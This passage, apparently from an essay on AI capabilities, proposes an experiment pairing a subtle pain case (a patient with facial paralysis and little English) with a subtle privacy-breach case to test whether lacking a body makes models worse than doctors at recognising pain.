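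The same method could test whether lacking a body makes models worse at recognising pain. One case could involve a patient who can't wince because her face is paralysed and who speaks too little English to describe what she feels. The case would mention only that she has stopped chewing on the side of her bad tooth and wakes several times a night. A model that had only learned to associate pain with groans and grimaces would probably miss hers. Researchers could pair this case with one where similarly small clues show that someone has read her medical records without permission, and give both to models and doctors. If the models did as well as the doctors on the privacy case but much worse on the pain case, that would be the first good evidence that lacking a body was the problem.
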